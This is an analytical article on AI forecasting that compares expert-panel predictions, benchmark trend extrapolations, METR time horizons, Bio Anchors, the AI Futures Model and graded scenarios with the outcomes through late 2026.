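In the first survey, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a widely useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

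The organizers had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal describes why a predicted vote share isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

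The expected vote share can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. Let p be that probability, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it didn't. The expected vote share is pa + (1 − p)b. If the panel is certain to be unanimous and right, a is 1, b is 0, and a vote share of 23% means a probability of 23%. If a is 80% and b is 10%, the same 23% implies a probability of about 19%. If a is 60% and b is 20%, it implies about 8%. Panelists weren't asked for a or b, so readers can't work out from the published figure how likely the panelists thought rapid progress was.

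A critic who commented under titotal's post had raised this problem and two others. The first was that the report had left out the words "best matching". The institute quickly agreed to add them, and later rewrote its main claim to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the rapid scenario fits best. The critic also objected that even the slow scenario assumed a good deal of progress, which left no suitable option for a panelist who expected AI to stall. A member of the institute's team replied that panelists were able to choose the nearest match, and that the question was never meant to cover the extremes.

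Good Judgment has made a similar complaint about a later survey. When the institute summarized its fifth wave in February 2026, it called superforecasters the "most bullish" group on AI forecasting, because their median date for AI to beat the superforecaster score on ForecastBench was 2028, against 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a passage from the full report, missing from the summary, which says that many forecasters thought such a win would mean little, partly because the AI systems get many attempts. AI systems had roughly caught up by July, so even the superforecasters' date now seems more likely to have been too late than too early.

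### Forecasts and outcomes so far

Most of the panel's questions run to 2030 or later, but AI has already passed the forecast on some of them. Todd, a panel member who was also grading personal forecasts at the time, is the source for most of these outcomes.

| Question | Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, public 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, public 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
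| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
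| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium problem, by 2030 | Experts 20% | OpenAI published a proof in September 2026; no prize so far |

On FrontierMath, superforecasters gave much the same forecasts as the experts. The typical expert's 75th percentile for 2030 was 93%, which means they saw less than a one in four chance of a score like the one AI reached more than four years early.

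The AI Digest respondents had done better on the same benchmark with less information. They forecast 40% for the end of 2025 about a year ahead, whereas the panel forecast 31% halfway through the year. This is partly because the panel's organizers showed their experts Epoch AI's measurement of 19%, while AI Digest showed later respondents OpenAI's 24%. In August 2025, while the first results were still coming in or shortly after, a Gemini model scored 29%, which left the experts' forecast only two points above the record with four months to go.

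In their written reasons, some experts drew opposite conclusions from the same idea, that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. One panelist with a high forecast wrote that gains would speed up as scores approached 50%. Panelists with low forecasts commonly thought the fast part was over. But an ordinary S-curve that ends near 100% is steepest at 50%, so anyone who thought the curve was flattening at 19% had to believe that AI would never solve most of the problems. Some did believe this, including a mathematician who doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics.

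Even an S-curve extrapolation would have underestimated the score. On an S-curve, the log-odds of the score, ln(s/(1 − s)), rise at a constant rate. They rose from −1.45 (a score of 19%) in April 2025 to −0.38 (40.7%) at the end of the year. At that rate, the score would have reached about 67% eight and a half months later, in September 2026, far above the panel's forecast for 2027 but 27 points below the actual result.

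The programming question is a noisier test. The median expert in the November 2025 survey expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. According to a comment under the institute's post, the hard subset had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each and three between them. The experts' forecast for 2026 was therefore about two problems. Todd gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight problems. On either figure, AI reached the experts' 2030 forecast within weeks, but by solving only a handful of extra problems.

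The panel's questions on time horizons use measurements by the evaluation group METR, which rates the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, when the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasts for December were 3 to 3.5 hours, so a single model had already made nearly all of the progress that the panel expected in the rest of the year. For tasks of eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. This is one of the questions on which superforecasters expected faster progress than experts.

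Revenue forecasts depend on an accounting choice. AI companies sell some services through partners, such as cloud providers, which keep part of the price. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the partner keeps $20, the AI company can report $100 or $80. The July total of $100 billion was 11% above the superforecasters' figure for December. If counting only the companies' own share reduced the total by more than a tenth, it would have been below the forecast in July, although the forecast would still have looked low with five months left. A revenue question therefore needs to state which method applies, and totals for two companies that count differently shouldn't be added without an adjustment.

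The panel's forecasts of AI use at work also had a problem with their starting point. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that generative AI assisted about 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the share in November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the organizers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. Todd reports that most panelists expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the outcome was 5.7%. Those panelists expected the share to double within the year, but because they started from 2%, they forecast roughly the level it had already reached.

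The experts' median forecast on the Millennium problems was 20% for 2030, but a quarter of them gave at least even odds and another quarter gave 10% or less, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some of the low forecasts rested on the two-year wait for a prize. Others rested on the belief that language models can't produce the new concepts such a problem needs, or that an Olympiad medal is no evidence of ability on problems that take up whole careers. Events in September 2026 weakened those beliefs but didn't affect the argument about the waiting period. Two people who gave 10% for different reasons will still receive identical scores, which is a good reason to collect forecasters' reasoning along with their numbers.

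The resolution rule also mattered for a question in the ninth wave, which asked panelists when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) concludes that the order did not count because customers already had those models. The question therefore stayed open even though a government had stepped in.

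### AGI dates and the update of June 2026

In June 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. As with the scenarios, the panel itself will decide whether this has happened, since the panelists forecast when more than half of them will agree that AGI exists.

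The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047. Because these dates assume it happens before 2100, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40% (80% × 50%). Their overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is in about 2057 on a straight line between 2050 and 2065. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.

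These dates were not themselves a revision, because the Forecasting Research Institute gives no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare them with. What the panelists revised was their answer to a question from the first survey, about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. It uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. For people who answered both times, about nine months apart, the average expected level moved as follows:

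| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and nearly caught up with them. Only asking the same people again can show this, because a new sample, like those in the AI Impacts surveys, might differ for other reasons. The movement was still modest, with 74% of participants staying within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rising by more than a point and 11% falling by more than a point. During those nine months, AI overtook the experts' 2025 forecast for FrontierMath and matched their 2030 forecast for hard programming problems. The answers predate the Navier-Stokes proof.

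In later waves, the panel's experts made forecasts conditional on the slow and rapid scenarios. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people by 2050 at 1% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 5% if it is rapid. In the tenth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Conditional questions avoid the confusion between votes and probabilities, but nobody will ever be able to score the forecasts for scenarios that don't happen.

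## Trend extrapolation and timeline models

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend. Trend rules are also easy to apply, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But forecasters have to choose the quantity, the scale and the starting date. In 2025 and 2026, those choices could move a benchmark forecast by more than 30 points, or the predicted date of human-level AI by a decade.

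### Extrapolating a benchmark score

The simplest method is to extend a straight line through past scores. The record on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Nine more months at that pace would give about 70% for September 2026, but the actual score was 94%. A straight line also has no ceiling, so this one passes 100% in mid-2027.

Forecasters often use the log-odds of the score instead, ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the S-curve estimate for the expert panel's FrontierMath question. This scale has no upper limit. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Each doubling of the odds adds the same amount, so the step from 2% to 4% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%.

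The reason for using this scale comes from the way test designers analyze exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines several mathematics benchmarks with a method called item response theory. It assumes that a system of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is how sharply the problem separates strong systems from weak ones. Rearranging gives ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b). If all the problems were alike and ability grew steadily, the log-odds of the score would therefore rise in a straight line. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, so the straight line is only an approximation.

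On FrontierMath, the log-odds rose from ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89 to ln(0.407/0.593) = −0.38, or by 3.52 in a year. Another nine months adds 2.64 and brings them to 2.26, which is a score of 91%. The answer changes a great deal if the line starts from o3's 24% instead:

| Line drawn to 40.7% from | Log-odds forecast for September 2026 | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, late 2024 | 91% | 70% |
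| 24%, December 2024 | 55% | 53% |

The two starting points are only weeks apart. A forecaster at the end of 2025 had to decide whether o3's jump was part of the trend, and could reasonably have treated it as a one-time gain. With the later starting point, the choice of scale made almost no difference, because log-odds are nearly linear in the middle of the range.

The log-odds forecast is also sensitive to small differences in very low scores, so a few problems solved or missed in 2024 move the 2026 forecast by several points. If the record in late 2024 had been 1%, the forecast would have been 94%, which matches the actual score, but a record of 4% would have given a forecast of 85%.

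The scores also don't form a consistent series, because the 24% is OpenAI's own measurement and Epoch AI's was lower. Epoch AI also scores the hardest tier of problems separately from the other three, so the scores are comparable only if they cover the same tiers. The example is more useful for explaining the method than for judging its accuracy, since a forecaster who chose the log-odds line after seeing the 94% would not have predicted it.

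### METR's time horizons

Benchmark scores say little about what an AI system can do on the job. METR's time horizons, which the expert panel also forecast, are an alternative. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. It then runs an AI system six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, the curve can be written as

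p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the t at which p(t) = 0.8, or h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI systems usually finish them much faster. A system with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in two hours, because the people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand and are closer to new hires or freelancers.

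In March 2025 METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of h₀ would grow to h₀ × 2^(m/7) after m months, or 3.3-fold in a year. METR added that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but this was based on only six models. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow eightfold in a year.

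In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, and those of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The new tasks alone changed the trend. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at about three and a half months. It also predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

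Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. A seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 6.8 hours for the newer model, and a four-month doubling time predicts 8.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The point estimate favors the faster rate, but the interval is too wide to rule out the slower one.

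Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had used the same trend to make a forecast in January. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she recalls that the long-run rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She forecast 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours, because the recent trend might be faster. A few weeks later, after Opus 4.6, she judged the forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. She based this on Opus 4.6 solving 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours in METR's set at least some of the time, not on the 12-hour figure.

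She also expected that METR would struggle to measure such systems. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its estimates and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Starting from Opus 4.5, a four-month doubling time reaches 16 hours in early June and a seven-month doubling time reaches it in late October, so METR hit the limit of reliable measurement close to the date implied by the faster trend.

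In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's replacement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the replacement includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and progress was still exponential for some abilities. AI systems did worse on tasks that depend on judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

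Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the extrapolations don't hold outside the benchmark. Some forecasters estimate newer models' unmeasured METR horizons from their benchmark scores. Naam compares these estimates with the companies' own figures for real research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR had already warned that AI systems do worse on messy tasks and that its horizons don't describe whole jobs. Naam's comparison is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of automation than to the trend itself.

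### When the trend changed pace

A forecaster who knows when progress sped up can extrapolate from that date. Epoch AI looked for such a date in four measures: METR's horizons, the mathematics index, an index of results on an unusual set of machine learning problems called WeirdML, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Then it added a data point and repeated the test. This is a fair way to compare extrapolation rules because each curve is tested on scores that weren't used to fit it.

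On three of the measures, the best rule was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 with a one-time jump in scores, and their line then rose two to three times as fast as the line for ordinary models. The pace of progress on WeirdML did not change. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained models for those conditions.

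Epoch AI published this in April 2026, well over a year after the change. Several other accelerating curves also fit each measure well, but they give very different forecasts when extended for years. The measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Extrapolating to other kinds of work would need evidence from that work.

### Cotra's biological anchors

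Timeline models are meant to forecast the arrival of AI that can do what people do, which has no past trend to extrapolate. Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors, was the most influential. It estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and then projects when somebody will have that much.

Cotra estimated the amount needed from several biological reference points, including the computing power of the human brain and all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes how she made the estimate for a brain-sized network. She assumed a network of about 10¹⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with about 10¹¹ for GPT-3. She then estimated from scaling laws, which relate a network's size and training to its performance, that training would take H × 10³⁰ operations,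 while GPT-3 took about 10²³. H depends on how long the system must wait to learn whether an action worked, which is a second for a slot machine and perhaps ten years for starting a company.

Cotra projected the supply of "effective compute" by multiplying the growth rates of spending on AI, computation per dollar, and algorithmic progress, meaning the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given ability. Her median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s.

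In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors model with Epoch AI's data (discussed in Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten). Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices. She did not account for training runs getting longer, and she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the 3.6 she forecast.

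After six years, growth of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 2,200, while growth of 10.7 times a year multiplies it by about 1.5 million. Algorithmic progress makes up about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's forecast of 3.6 included a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, which leaves about 2.8 for spending and hardware, compared with their actual growth of 3.6 times a year.

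A simplified version of the model shows why this one number mattered so much. Suppose that human-level AI needs 10¹² times as much effective compute as was available in 2020. If spending and hardware together grow c times a year and algorithms improve a times a year, the wait in years is

T = 12 / (log₁₀ c + log₁₀ a)

| Inputs | c | a | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8 | 1.3 | 21.6 years |
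| Cotra's, with the actual rate for algorithms | 2.8 | 3.0 | 13.0 years |
| Epoch AI's | 3.6 | 3.0 | 11.7 years |

Correcting one input brings the date forward by more than eight years. A tenfold error in the computation needed shifts it by only 1.8 years at Cotra's growth rate, because that error applies only once, whereas an error in the growth rate compounds every year. Cotra's full model has more parts than this calculation and gave later dates. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it gave a median of 2043, which moved to 2030 when Crox put in Epoch AI's numbers.

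Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, or about 68% progress a year. She slowed the rate because she thought progress on a broad, unfamiliar goal would be harder than on a fixed benchmark. Even the unadjusted figure was about a third of the true rate. Researchers had already made the easy gains on that old task, and later work found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

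The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those in today's typical forecasts. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had pointed out that it used single values for important growth rates. Using a range for algorithmic progress, such as 30% to 200% a year, would have given the early dates far more probability, and testing each input would have shown which one to research next.

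Not everybody agrees that one parameter was the problem. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Alexander replies in effect that the extreme reference points cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle, though he allows that this may have been luck. The simplified model gives the critic some support. The requirement is proportional to H, so raising H from one second to one year multiplies it by about 30 million. At Cotra's growth rate, that is a difference of more than 13 years, larger than the effect of the error on algorithms. Nobody can settle this until somebody builds such a system and the true requirement is known.

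A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure shaped Cotra's forecast, and that if she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input until the date looked respectable again. Alexander replies that she had little room to do so because the study she used was the only suitable one at the time. The commenter counters that Cotra later shortened her timeline by making about five changes to the model, none of which was simply to raise that rate. With so many adjustable inputs, it is hard to prove that an author didn't adjust a model to reach a preferred date, but nothing in the record shows that Cotra did.

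### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. Like Bio Anchors, it tracks effective compute. Instead of comparing AI with brains, it asks how much effective compute would automate programming, and it includes feedback, so that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model's authors adjust its results by judgment before publishing their own dates:

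| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The first version estimated the necessary effective compute from METR's time horizons. In the April revision, described in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's new set of tasks, added three new models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, roughly a third of his total revision.

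The result depends even more on the shape of the trend. In spring 2026, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, which is 10.4 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, the trend would reach that length around September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. His earlier date requires the doublings to get shorter over time.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call these weaknesses "huge" and admit that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They added two other ways to estimate the necessary compute, from company revenue and from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that u − 1, where u is the uplift, doubles every d months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is

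T = d × log₂((20 − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2 and d = 5, which gives 21 months and a date of May 2028. The evidence on u was poor. METR's experiment with programmers had found 1.04 to 1.2, which was probably too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part, while Anthropic staff reported 4 in a survey. With d unchanged, u = 1.04 gives a date in 2030 and u = 4 gives September 2027.

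Kokotajlo guessed the inputs before seeing the results, and the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters would be, because he supplied the guesses for all three methods. Lifland predicted a later date than the model did, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, he had done the same with the project's previous model and felt that this had worked out well.

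### A doubled pace at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Associated Press reported the finding on the day of publication (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

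Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

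Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Effective compute grows partly because companies buy more chips, which AI research does little to speed up, so algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate. With Epoch AI's growth rates from the table above, they must improve about 3.2 times as fast, just above Cotra's range of two to three. Better algorithms also require computation for experiments, not only researchers' labor. If labor and experiments matter equally and the supply of computation is fixed, progress grows with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because each new idea is harder to find. Anthropic's staff had informally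 reported 12 times.

The forecast changed more in November than in any earlier update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone, which is about what a total speed-up of 1.9 would give if AI accounted for 80% of the gain. Their August model, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a system good enough to replace a company's human researchers, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance of arrival before 2029.

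The team used several methods to reach the new date. Simple extrapolations of research ability, automation at Anthropic and reported uplift gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The team also kept only the simulations from the August model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. This second method is weak because it relies on the few runs that were unlikely under the model, and if the surprise means the model was badly built, those runs are flawed too. When it published, the team was still investigating what had gone wrong, and it called its analysis highly preliminary.

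Others were less surprised. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, in its document on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. But Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers whose estimates informed the August forecast, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Earlier in 2026, Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster, and thought a larger model was among the more plausible explanations for the jump in scores.

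### Is frequent revision learning or noise?

The size of a forecaster's revisions gives a rough test of whether they reflect evidence or noise. If a forecaster starts at probability p₀ and responds correctly to new evidence until the outcome is known, the expected change at each revision is zero, and the squared changes add up to p₀(1 − p₀) on average. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, that is 0.25. One jump from 50% to 80% adds 0.09, which is consistent with learning. Seven moves back and forth between 50% and 70% add up to 0.28 and still leave the question open, which looks more like noise.

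The AI Futures Project has made too few revisions to support a firm conclusion, but they don't look random. Its dates moved later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. The April and November revisions followed identifiable new measurements. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, so they are weak evidence that the forecasters were responding too slowly. Cotra's experience is consistent with this, since she raised her forecast above the long-run trend and still found it too low within weeks. Lifland added extra time for undiscovered mistakes, which was also an adjustment in the wrong direction, judging by the group's view in November.

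Some revisions came from changes in how progress was measured or in the authors' impressions. METR's new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time before any new model appeared, and Kokotajlo's threshold of one year instead of three was a judgment call. The November revision depends heavily on which comparison is used. If METR's 1.4 for all developers is the better figure, and AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is about 1.3. That is the top of the range Greenblatt expected and would have justified a much smaller revision. METR had evidence for its higher figure that it couldn't publish, so readers must decide how much to trust its judgment.

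Frequent revision makes these forecasts easier to evaluate. The August model gave the November speed-up a 4% probability, which earns a poor Brier score of at least 0.92 if the 1.7 estimate is right. Cotra's 2020 median, by contrast, couldn't be scored for decades, and finding its faulty input took five years and somebody else's data.

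## Written scenarios

A trend model gives a date for a milestone, while a written scenario describes how the world might get there, with dated events in technology, business and politics. People have graded at least three scenarios about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published "What 2026 Looks Like" in 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in 2024. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in 2025.

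### One path and a distribution

Kokotajlo explained the method to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The writer makes a best guess about the next year, treats it as settled, and then asks what would follow in the year after, keeping each step consistent with the earlier ones. Kokotajlo says that writing out a possibility sometimes makes it look more plausible, because every step makes sense, and sometimes less plausible, because he can't fix the plot holes. Writing also raises new questions. For example, he only began to wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings when he reached that part of the 2021 story.

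A detailed scenario will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. If it makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, on average about 16 will be right, but the chance that all 20 are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. It therefore makes more sense to count the correct claims than to ask whether the whole scenario came true. In practice the claims depend on each other, so one early mistake can make several later claims wrong. Because a scenario gives no probabilities, readers can't tell a claim the author thought 90% likely from one the author thought 40% likely.

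Writers usually follow the path they consider most likely, which makes the scenario's dates modal forecasts. For AI milestones the median date, the point of even odds, is usually later, because an event can't arrive before today but could take decades. Suppose the wait follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for lopsided quantities, with median m and spread σ. The most likely wait is then

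m × e^(−σ²)

With a median of four years and σ = 0.7, the most likely wait is about two and a half years. Someone who believed this in April 2025 would have written a scenario set in September 2027, even though they thought the event would probably happen later.

Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in August 2026 Eli Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 50% date is less than three years after his 10% date but about 40 years before his 90% date.

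### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote the 2021 essay alone, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He looked at existing technology and asked what the obvious next step would be. Models that predict text could become chatbots, chatbots could learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and several of them could then check one another's work. He projected the growth of models by extending trends from Ajeya Cotra's research. The table draws on the interview with Collier and on Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the later scenario.

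| Forecast from 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models write "notes to self" and work together in "bureaucracies" | Chain-of-thought reasoning and agent frameworks |
| By 2023, revenue repays training costs of over $100 million within about a year | OpenAI had annualized revenue of about $2 billion at the end of 2023 |
| The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
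| By 2025, developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Broadly right |
| In 2026, AI assistants arrive and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right on assistants, too low on users |
| New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024 | The factories came late and the shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into political camps by 2026 | Mostly wrong |
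| Developers train language models on games such as Diplomacy to make them into agents | They used coding, mathematics and web research, and an AI had already played Diplomacy well in 2022 |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded every claim in the essay that could count as a prediction for 2022 to 2024. Of 35 predictions, it marked 19 as right, nine as ambiguous or partly right and seven as wrong. (Its summary row gives eight and six for the last two categories because of an addition error.) Accuracy fell each year, from seven of nine right for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Claims about technology were more accurate than claims about society.

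The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The predictions marked wrong were all speculative, with a difficulty of at least 3. The average mark for correctness was 1.43 out of 2, although the counts above imply 1.34. A similar review gave Isaac Asimov's predictions 0.82, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who is Kokotajlo's colleague. The grader also had no baseline for comparison. Selection is another problem, since people went back to this essay partly because it had turned out well, and nobody has collected the failed scenarios from 2021. Kokotajlo says that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

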